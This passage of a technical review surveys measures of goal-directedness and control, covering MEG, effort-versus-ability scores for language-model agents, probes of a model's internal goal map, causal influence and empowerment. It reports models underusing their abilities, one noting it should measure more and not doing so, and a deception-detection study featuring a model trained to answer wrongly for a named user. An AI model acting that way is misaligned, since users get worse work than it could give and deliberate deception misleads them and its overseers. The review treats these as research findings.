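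A more serious difficulty is that an agent may have a goal without the ability to pursue it. A hungry mouse with no sense of smell, in a dark corridor, would score zero for seeking cheese because nothing it could do would improve its chances of finding any. MEG therefore can't distinguish this mouse from one that doesn't want cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how we could know that a mouse wants cheese rather than this particular piece, one brand, or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by changing the mouse's options. For example, if the mouse picks randomly between cheddar and brie, its score for cheddar is zero. But there are always finer distinctions to draw, and no finite set of experiments will rule out every alternative goal. The same ambiguity affects inferred rewards, and MEG doesn't remove it.

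Another objection involves two mice that want the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and each may be trying to predict or fool the other. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that allowing for this mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. If one mouse has a fixed policy, MacDermott and colleagues could treat it as part of the other's environment and calculate MEG as usual. That doesn't help when both mice are learning, so the objection is serious in that case.

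Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside an agent avoids these problems, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance. However, both tasks involved sorting points into classes, which is not much like pursuing a goal, and activations may be easier to read than weights. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the approximate positions of the agent and its goal from the activations of a language model moving around a grid.

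The two sides disagree less about objectivity than they seem to. MacDermott and colleagues already state each score relative to a goal or a set of target variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. We can describe this as its goal, but we need something other than its behaviour to decide whether the goal is meaningful. One principle they suggest is to choose the description with the most predictive or explanatory power.

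A measurement that depends on a choice of description can still be right or wrong. Two observers who agree on the goal, the environment and the agent's policy will calculate the same MEG score, and the left-turner cannot score above zero for evenly placed cheese. Dennett makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page. He says that human affairs contain patterns that persist through all sorts of physical disturbance, and that we describe them in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. In his view, a successful prediction based on those concepts would look miraculous to anyone who lacked them.

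Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents. They cite research on mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task without the animals needing an explicit representation of the goal. That finding is compatible with MEG, which makes no assumption about an agent's internal workings. Anyone observing a simulation would still have to decide which outcomes to track and how much persistence to expect by chance.

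## Testing language model agents for goal-directedness

A language model can act as an agent if a program reads its output, carries out any commands in it and adds the results to the conversation. People give these agents goals in ordinary words, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. Calculating MEG for the stated goal would be useful, but it is harder for a language model than for a mouse in a corridor.

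### Why MEG is hard to apply

MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score for the text a model writes would mean little. A model that always picks the most likely of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gets the maximum score for its own actions, as any deterministic policy does. That maximum is ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5 nats per token, so a 200-token answer scores about 2,300 nats whether it solves the user's problem or is nonsense.

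Scoring the effects of the text avoids this, but the observer still has to run other policies in the same environment. There are many alternatives, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token continuations.

The target must also include the instruction. Suppose half of an agent's users tell it to go left, the other half tell it to go right, and it always obeys. It scores zero for every goal that concerns only its position, but 0.69 for the goal of being where the user asked.

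Researchers can avoid most of these problems by putting the model in a small world with a few possible moves. But for a known goal, MEG depends only on the agent's average utility. A weak agent that does its best gets the same score as a strong one that hardly tries, if their average utility is the same.

### Separating effort from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards a given goal. Their score is

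GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means no better than random. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

For example, one task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are random between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose one model measures well enough to average 17.2 cm but averages 16.1 cm. It achieves 1.1 cm of the 2.2 cm it could have gained over random choice, so its score is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5. A clumsier model that averages 16.0 cm, the most it is capable of, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

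The researchers tested the models on four tasks and tested the abilities each task requires separately.

| Task | What the model does | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measures blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Knows the heights and divides the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Listing the options, calculating heights, picking the best option |
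| Plan and execute | Divides the blocks in the same way, then builds the towers | Listing, calculating, picking, building |
| Combined | Measures the blocks, then divides them and builds the towers | All five |

The typical measurement error is 10% of the block's height, but the model can repeat measurements any number of times. Repetition matters because, with five blocks, neighbouring heights differ by only 0.83 cm on average. In the tasks of building towers from all the blocks, the environment replaces one action in five with a random one and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

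To estimate R* for information gathering, the researchers took the block heights from a real run and added errors the model had made when it only had to estimate a height. They picked the two blocks that looked tallest with these errors and recorded their true heights. They repeated this 10,000 times and used similar simulations for the other tasks.

The evaluation covered eight models, tested in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both appeared to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness (a score of 1) on information gathering and the combined task, but the gap could be due to chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short on at least one task, although several reached full goal-directedness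 on cognitive effort.

The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them, building towers that were not the best available.

The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high scores because they built towers as well during the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect builders in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

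Everitt and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations made the models worse, by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length was not the main cause of their poor performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, but they remained well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

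The models ranked roughly the same on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. But if a model also performs below its ability on the subtasks, R* will be too low and its score too high. A model trained to be brief may also take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, a goal that the score doesn't cover.

Like MEG, the formula compares the agent with random behaviour, but it compares their results instead of predicting individual actions. It has no entropy term. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability might deal with cases like the stone that can't move. For the stone, however, R* equals R₀, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

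### Preferences and effort in newer models

Later experiments used more recent models but measured different things. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in one country or another, and used its choices to fit a utility to each outcome. These utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them.

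The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome. A panel of other language models compared entries written for outcomes the writing model had ranked high with entries for outcomes it had ranked low. The entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

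The models could have done better work. When the researchers added an appeal to try hard, the resulting entries won 76.8% of the time and clearly improved in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. This fits the finding by Everitt and colleagues that models do not use all of their ability. Part of the gain may be stylistic, because the appeal also produced longer texts with rarer words, and the judges tended to favour both.

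Like MEG, the method relies on prediction, though it doesn't calculate causal entropy. It counts utilities as real to the extent that they predict choices. By that standard, the models had consistent preferences when choosing between outcomes, but those preferences didn't help predict how well the models wrote. One possible reason is that a model doesn't expect its essay to cause a sponsor to fund anything.

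*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines whether models mention their goal in 946 written plans from timed games of Risk, a board game about conquering territory. Gemini referred explicitly to winning the game in 58.5% of its plans, compared with 3.1% for Claude, 1.4% for Kimi and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. Across all the models, players gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans included such language and 4.1 on turns when they did not.

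Naming the goal is therefore correlated with success, but may not cause it. Nearly all the plans that name the goal are Gemini's, so the correlation could reflect other differences between Gemini and the other models. Gemini also mentioned winning more often when it was ahead, in 100% of plans when it held at least 20 territories and in 39.8% when it held fewer than 10. A strong position could both prompt Gemini to mention winning and make further conquests easier. A fairer comparison would use turns by the same model in similar positions.

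### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues studied the behaviour and internal workings of one model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid by moving up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model received the entire grid as text at every step, so a wrong move couldn't be due to missing information.

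The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence that the model was responding to the goal rather than following a habit such as "go right", which would fail on a rotated grid.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. These detours didn't help it reach the stated goal, but they would be expected if it had a goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

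The entropy of the model's moves, estimated by counting how often it made each move, rose as the grids became larger and more maze-like. The model's own probabilities could not be used for this estimate, because once the model has written out its reasoning, it gives the chosen move a probability close to 1. Whether the model looks unpredictable therefore depends on whether the observer treats the reasoning as already known.

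If the model's choice depends only on the current grid, the average entropy of its moves approximates its causal entropy per move. None of the other experiments on language models comes closer to calculating causal entropy. With only ten runs per grid, the estimate is probably too low, because a square that the model visits only once adds no entropy. Arghal and colleagues used entropy to describe the model's uncertainty and did not calculate MEG, although it could be calculated for a small grid with known rules. They compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy, whereas MEG would also allow for less competent pursuit of the goal.

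### Looking for the goal inside the model

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to see what the model represented internally. Probes are small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. One probe predicted whether each square was the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, and was right about 70% of the time overall. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls.

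Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The map's accuracy, however, fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout of the grid to the next move.

The researchers worked out the best moves on the map decoded from the model's activations and compared them with the moves it made. This let them check whether a wrong move made sense given how the model appeared to represent the map.

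| Wall density | Moves that were best on the real grid | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were best on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent, and both indicate that the model keeps track of the goal and mostly moves towards it. Arghal and colleagues attribute many of its mistakes to an imprecise internal map of the grid. But the last column needs a baseline, because an inaccurate map unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the real grid accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does (87% against 82.5%).

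The decoded maps do better if the researchers allow several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, and count a move as correct if it is best for any of them. The improvement may reflect real uncertainty in the model, but this test is also easier to pass, since with enough candidates almost any move will be best for one of them.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so Arghal and colleagues ran preliminary interventions, replacing activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its move. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect.

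In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) obtained stronger causal evidence from Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. They had it write programs in several steps and identified 122 attention heads whose output encoded the next step. Attention heads are components that bring in information from earlier text. When the researchers copied the output of these 122 heads from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The heads had therefore passed on more than the next few tokens, since the step is written differently in the two languages.

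The model could still do the next step when the 122 heads were the only ones in its upper layers that could read the instructions, so they were enough for the task. They weren't essential, because the model also managed when only those heads were blocked from reading the instructions, and its performance dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked 250 heads. The model seems to work out its current aim afresh by rereading the instructions and checking its progress, rather than holding one continuous intention.

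The user had asked for these steps, so the experiment shows how the model represents an instruction. It doesn't show that the model would pursue the result by other means if something got in the way. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet obstacles.

### How much behaviour can reveal

Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for looking inside a model. A model may fail because it lacks ability, and a model with the wrong goal may behave well during testing. They also cite Bellot and colleagues' proof that an agent's past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in new conditions.

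The reasoning behind that proof is easy to follow in the earlier example of a medical AI. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B works for 40%. A new drug will hold every patient's blood pressure at the same level. Suppose 40% of patients were already at that level, and that A worked for all of them and B for half of them.

For the other 60%, nobody has seen how either treatment works at the new blood pressure. The AI might expect it to work for none of them or for all of them. It could therefore expect A to succeed in anything from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B in anything from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the AI might choose either treatment. In general, observers can rule out B only if

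P(A works and pressure at new level) > P(B works and pressure at new level) + P(pressure not at new level).

If 70% of patients had already been at the new level, with the same success rates among them, A would succeed at least 70% of the time and B at most 65%. Observers could then be sure that the AI would not choose B. Testing the AI under more conditions narrows the ranges further. But if observers know only that something about the patients will change, not how, they cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

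The analysis so far assumes that observers know the AI's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a stand-in, such as its own idea of good health instead of the intended medical marker. They suppose that in at least 90% of cases where the marker indicates success, the AI's own measure does too. Under this assumption, the worst case for A drops from 40 percentage points below B to 64 points below.

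No data could rule out a treatment under that assumption alone, because it doesn't limit how often the AI's own measure counts a failure as a success. B might therefore look perfect to the AI. Observers would also need to know how the AI judges cases where the marker shows failure.

### When beliefs and desires are both unknown

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. If a hungry mouse goes left, we can infer that it believes there is food on the left, because we know that mice want food. Without that knowledge, we could explain the same move equally well by supposing that the mouse believes the food is on the right and wants to avoid it.

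Observers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires, so they can't determine either from its actions alone. Its beliefs are also less stable than an animal's. An experimenter who changes the prompt to see how the model responds may change what it believes or only prompt it to play a role.

Some behaviour may not come from beliefs about the outcome. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. The model could have a plan to mislead Alice, but it has more likely learned a fixed response to the name. Testing this requires changing what Alice knows or what would follow from misleading her, and seeing whether the model adapts.

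In a purely conversational setting, what a model says can't be clearly separated from what it does. If it makes two contradictory statements, there is no more reason to treat one as its real belief than the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study because their actions can contradict their words, though more realistic settings also allow more explanations for an agent's behaviour.

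Gemini 1.5 Pro took few measurements in the block-stacking run. On its own, this could mean either that the model thought one reading per block was enough or that it gave little weight to accuracy. The model also remarked that it should probably take more measurements, which is evidence against the first explanation, but only if its words are a reliable guide to what it believed.

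## Measuring how much control an action has over an outcome

MEG is zero for any goal an agent can't influence. But control over an outcome doesn't prove purpose. The three mice in the corridor have the same control over getting the cheese, since each could go to either end, but only the seeker uses that control to get it.

Most measures of control start from mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Researchers in this area usually work in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin has 1 bit of entropy (0.69 nats).

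### Causal action influence

A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. Early in training, the arm spends most of its time elsewhere and learns little about moving the object. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure called causal action influence to pick out the moments when the arm's actions matter. When the environment is in state s, the influence on an object is

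C(s) = H(object's next state given s) − H(object's next state given s and the action),

where the agent chooses its action uniformly at random. This is the mutual information between the action and the object's next state in that particular situation.

In the earlier lamp example, pressing the button raises the probability of light from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent presses half the time, at random, the lamp lights half the time, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the light. Once we know whether the agent pressed, 0.47 bits remain, so the influence is 0.53 bits. If the button is disconnected and the lamp lights half the time regardless, knowing the action doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the influence is zero.

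Mutual information alone measures only statistical dependence. In the hidden-context example, the harmless action shares 0.17 bits with the reward in the observer's record, although it has no effect on the reward. Seitzer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent sees the full state, so nothing hidden can influence both the action and the outcome. They prove that, under this assumption, the measure is above zero exactly when the action has a direct causal effect on the object in that state. Whether it is above zero does not depend on which policy is used, as long as the policy sometimes tries every action.

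The size of the influence does depend on the policy. Under a uniform policy, which ignores the state, its average over states equals a measure of causal strength that Dominik Janzing and colleagues proposed in 2013. Their method cuts the causal link from action to outcome, feeds in an unrelated action, and measures how much the joint distribution changes.

The formula still requires seeing the full state, even though its actions are randomised. Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network on the agent's own experience to predict where the object will go, then compare its predictions for 64 random actions. If a hidden factor had influenced both the agent's actions and the object during that experience, the network would learn the same false association as the observer of the hidden context.

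The measure also can't identify which action was a cause. If the arm is next to an object and moves away, the object stays put, but it would have moved if the arm had pushed it. Seitzer and colleagues use a "but-for" test, which counts an action as a cause if knowing the action is necessary to know what happens to the object. By that test, every action in this situation is a cause, including moving away.

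### Using influence to train robot arms

Seitzer and colleagues first tested whether the measure could detect influence in two simulations. In one, an agent had to slide an object along a line by hitting it. In the other, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if the score ranks every state with influence above every state without it.

| Score used to detect influence | Sliding task | Robot arm |
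|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Physical contact | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the object's next state | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights in a transformer | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Contact is a poor guide because it misses times when the arm could have touched the object but didn't. Entropy fails because it counts all uncertainty about the object, including uncertainty the agent can't affect. The correct answers for the robot arm were approximate, since the researchers had to estimate how far the gripper could reach in one step.

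They then used the measure to speed up learning in tasks where the arm earned a reward only for reaching the goal. Their already strong baseline used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the arm achieved.

One use of the influence score was as an exploration bonus added to the task reward. With a well-chosen bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate at picking and placing four times faster than without one. A bonus that was too large outweighed the task reward. In a separate run with no task reward, the arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. It was rewarded only for influence, which it always had over an object in its grip, though an observer might conclude that it wanted the object in the air.

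Seitzer and colleagues also used the measure to choose better exploratory actions. The baseline agent took a random action 30% of the time to explore. Their agent instead considered several random actions and took the one whose predicted result differed most from the average. With this change, the arm needed about half as much experience to learn. Adding the bonus helped further.

The agent also used the measure to choose which past episodes to learn from again, replaying those with more total influence more often. The arm then learned 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with prioritised experience replay, a standard method that favours experiences the agent predicted badly. It did at least as well as a method with privileged knowledge of the physics. In one test, a rotating table moved the object without the arm's help, so movement alone was not a sign of control. With all three uses of the measure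 combined, the arm reached 95% success at picking and placing in 3,000 episodes.

These are large gains, although all the experiments were simulations. The researchers also told the algorithm which object mattered and gave it a state already divided into separate objects, a division that a robot with only a camera would have to work out. The measure covers only one step ahead, so it misses the arm's effects on one object through another. It also counts all influence on the object, whether or not it affects the reward, while other exploration methods distinguish between the two.

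### Interventional entropy and causal information gain

When something hidden may influence both the action and the outcome, we need to replace observing with intervening. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, do this by defining interventional entropy, which they call causal entropy, as the average uncertainty about an outcome Y after someone sets X from outside:

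H(Y after setting X) = Σ p′(x) H(Y given do(X = x)).

The probabilities p′(x) are how often the experimenter chooses each setting, and they needn't match how often X takes those values naturally. Causal information gain is the drop in uncertainty:

gain = H(Y) − H(Y after setting X).

Paul Griffiths and other philosophers of science had proposed a version in 2015 in which the experimenter chooses every setting equally often.

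Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, give the example Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y is then 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its entropy is

1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

If we set X to 0, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we set X to 1, Y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Either way, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, all of it due to N, so the gain is 0.5 bits.

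This assumes that we know the value X was set to. If an experimenter sets X to 1 a third of the time and doesn't tell us when, our uncertainty about Y is 1.46 bits, although the interventional entropy is still 1 bit.

In this example, mutual information would give the same answer as causal information gain, because nothing influences both X and Y. The two measures differ in the 2023 paper's example of an ice-cream shop, whose sales depend on the weather and on whether the shop advertises. The number of people wearing shorts also depends on the weather, and its mutual information with sales is 0.56 bits, compared with 0.41 for advertising. An owner relying on mutual information would therefore try to persuade people to wear shorts, but the causal information gain is zero for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

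### When the gain is negative or zero

Causal information gain can be negative, unlike mutual information. Simoes and colleagues give an example that works like a rarely used switch. Y is always 0 while the switch is off, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability while it is on. The switch is normally on a tenth of the time, so Y is 1 5% of the time and has an entropy of 0.29 bits. (The paper prints 2.04 bits, which is impossible for a variable with two values, but its formula gives 0.29.) If an experimenter turns the switch on half the time, the average uncertainty about Y given the switch's position is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. The gain is therefore 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.21 bits. It is negative because the experimenter has the switch on, where Y is unpredictable, more often than usual.

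An intervention can also make the gain negative by interrupting an agent that was responding to its surroundings. The seeker gets the cheese 80% of the time, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether it will succeed. If an experimenter makes it go left wherever the cheese is, it succeeds half the time and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit, so the gain is −0.28 bits. The gain is zero for the left-turner and the coin-flipper, which succeed half the time with or without the intervention. A negative gain can therefore be a sign of purposeful behaviour, but the switch, which has no purpose, also has a negative gain.

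An action can affect an outcome even when the gain is zero. Suppose an agent always presses the button for a lamp, which is therefore lit 90% of the time. The uncertainty about whether the lamp is lit is 0.47 bits. If an experimenter stops the agent from pressing, the lamp is lit 10% of the time and the uncertainty is again 0.47 bits, so the gain is zero. This happens because entropy depends on how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which outcome is more likely. This is a serious limitation when the outcome is a reward. Simoes and colleagues proved that a nonzero gain, whether positive or negative, does always imply a causal effect.

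Causal information gain also, surprisingly, breaks the data-processing inequality. Under this rule, if X affects Y and Y alone affects Z, then Z can't share more information with X than Y does, so we might expect control to weaken along a chain of causes. In a concrete version of Simoes and colleagues' example, a passenger is equally likely to take a red train or a blue one. The red train arrives at platform 1 or 2 at random, both in Leeds, and the blue train always arrives at platform 3, in York.

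| | Uncertainty beforehand | After putting the passenger on the red train | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| City | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The choice of train determines the city but not the platform, so the gain is larger for the city, which is the more distant outcome. The rule fails here because the experimenter always chooses the red train, whose platform is unpredictable. If the experimenter chose each train half the time, the gain would be 1 bit for both the platform and the city.

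The example shows that an agent can control an end better than the means to it, even though its MEG score would be at least as high for the means as for the end.

### Empowerment

Causal action influence assumes that the agent acts at random. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its future states. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, write the empowerment of a state s over h steps as

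E(s) = max I(state after h steps; sequence of h actions, given s),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent could reach. A mouse that can reach either end of a corridor has 1 bit. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero.

Seitzer and colleagues point out that their measure, causal action influence, is a lower bound on one-step empowerment. Suppose an agent has four buttons, and only one turns on a lamp. Pressing buttons at random lights the lamp a quarter of the time, so the causal action influence is 0.81 bits. The empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent could press the working button half the time.

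The action probabilities that achieve the maximum are used only to calculate empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Empowerment* (2013) that even an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't choose its actions with these probabilities. It compares states by their empowerment and moves towards those where it would have the most influence.

### Control and goals

Empowerment doesn't involve a goal, but it does limit how much an observer can learn about one. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study how an AI assistant could preserve the power of the person it helps. They define goal revelation as the mutual information between a person's goal and the path of states that follows, and they proved that

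goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to path ≤ empowerment.

Causal entropy builds on directed information, a measure by James Massey. A goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions, so the path can't contain more information about the goal than the actions put into it.

For example, suppose the observer can't see the cheese in the corridor and tries to infer which end it is at from where the mouse goes.

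| Mouse | Empowerment | Directed information | Goal revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Left-turner | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin-flipper | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

All three mice have the same empowerment, but the left-turner uses none of it. The coin-flipper uses all of it, though its turns carry no information about the cheese. The seeker's 0.28 bits equals its MEG score of 0.19 nats.

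Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. A perfect seeker with swapped controls would always go to the wrong end and never get any cheese, but its path would still reveal where the cheese was. MEG also fails to distinguish a mouse that avoids cheese from one that seeks it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found, however, that an agent that can reliably achieve any of several distinct goals must reveal which one it is pursuing, and must therefore have at least as much empowerment as goal revelation. In their simulations of random environments, the measures of empowerment, revelation and success were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

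Catenacci Volpi and Polani asked how much empowerment an agent can keep while it pursues a goal. They counted only ways of acting that achieve at least a chosen level of expected reward. In a 9 × 9 grid, an agent with no goal had an average of 1.93 bits of empowerment over two steps. As they raised the required reward, the average fell towards zero, because fewer routes earned enough reward, even though the agent could still physically move in the same directions.

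Valuing empowerment also changed the agent's behaviour. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, where the agent had few options. When the weight on the goal was 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it went one square in and stopped, and at 0.17 it went through to the goal. Keeping options open is sensible if the goal might change, but an agent that gives too much weight to empowerment may never reach its goal.

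### Empowerment and causal learning

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* that gaining control and learning about causes are almost the same thing. An experimenter tests whether X causes Y by varying X and checking whether Y varies with it, which amounts to looking for high mutual information between interventions and outcomes. Gopnik concludes that an agent that learns an accurate causal model must gain empowerment, and that an agent that gains empowerment will develop a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one.

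Empowerment also avoids a problem with rewarding curiosity. An agent that seeks novelty can get stuck watching static on a television, since the static is always new. An agent that seeks empowerment has no reason to watch, because its actions don't affect the static.

Some of Gopnik's evidence comes from infants. In 1979, Carolyn Rovee-Collier described experiments in which a ribbon tied a baby's foot to a mobile, so kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched the results. In related studies, babies kept making a mobile or lights respond even when they barely looked at them, which suggests control itself was rewarding. John Watson found that babies smiled and cooed when their own actions caused the effect but not when it happened independently.

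Toddlers also seem to learn causes from actions before they learn them from correlations. When two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light, they pushed the car themselves to get the light. When the car moved on its own, they learned the correlation, since they looked towards the light as the car approached the block, but they didn't try pushing the car.

The evidence supports a close link between control and causal learning, but Gopnik's claim that each necessarily increases the other is too strong for empowerment as usually defined. The formula includes the effects of the agent's actions but not what the agent knows. A mouse that learns how a door latch works has the same empowerment as before, because it could always have moved the latch. It can also gain empowerment by walking into a more open room without learning anything. *Empowerment Gain and Causal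 Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, acknowledges part of this problem. It notes that reinforcement learning doesn't usually treat an agent's internal model as part of its state, and calls for a formal theory that connects the two.

Yiu and colleagues also distinguish real actions from the ideal interventions of causal theory. An ideal intervention has no causes within the system it changes, but a person's beliefs about a system determine which experiments they try. In the prize-or-frog problem, for example, the expert's choice of box is not an ideal intervention, because it depends on where the prize is.

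### Finding subgoals with causal capacity

A measure of control can also help an agent break a long task into steps. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, look for places where a choice makes a large difference to what happens next, such as a crossroads. They define the causal capacity of a state as the entropy of the next state when the agent acts at random:

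C(s) = H(next state given s).

Causal capacity resembles path entropy but covers only one step ahead. To estimate it, the agent moves at random, and an algorithm groups the nearby places it could reach into clusters, which represent the available directions. In the mazes, a place became a subgoal if its causal capacity exceeded ln 2.5, equivalent to two and a half equally likely directions. A three-way junction therefore qualifies, but a corridor, with only two directions, does not. Inside buildings, the method mostly picked out doorways. A neural network then learned to predict which subgoal the agent should head for from each position.

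Yu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated mazes and two virtual copies of real buildings, one with three floors. The agent had to get from a random starting point to a random destination and earned the task reward only on arrival. Combined with TD3, a standard learning algorithm, the method achieved an average success rate at least 25% higher than the alternatives, including causal action influence. Training took about 5.1 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for TD3 alone. When the researchers replaced the subgoal predictor with a rule to head for the nearest subgoal, the agent struggled to complete the task.

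The comparison doesn't isolate the value of causal capacity, because the agent using it also received extra rewards for progress towards its subgoals, while agents using the competing methods did not. Causal action influence was also at a disadvantage because Seitzer and colleagues designed it to detect when a robot arm can move a separate object, whereas an agent in a maze can nearly always influence its own position.

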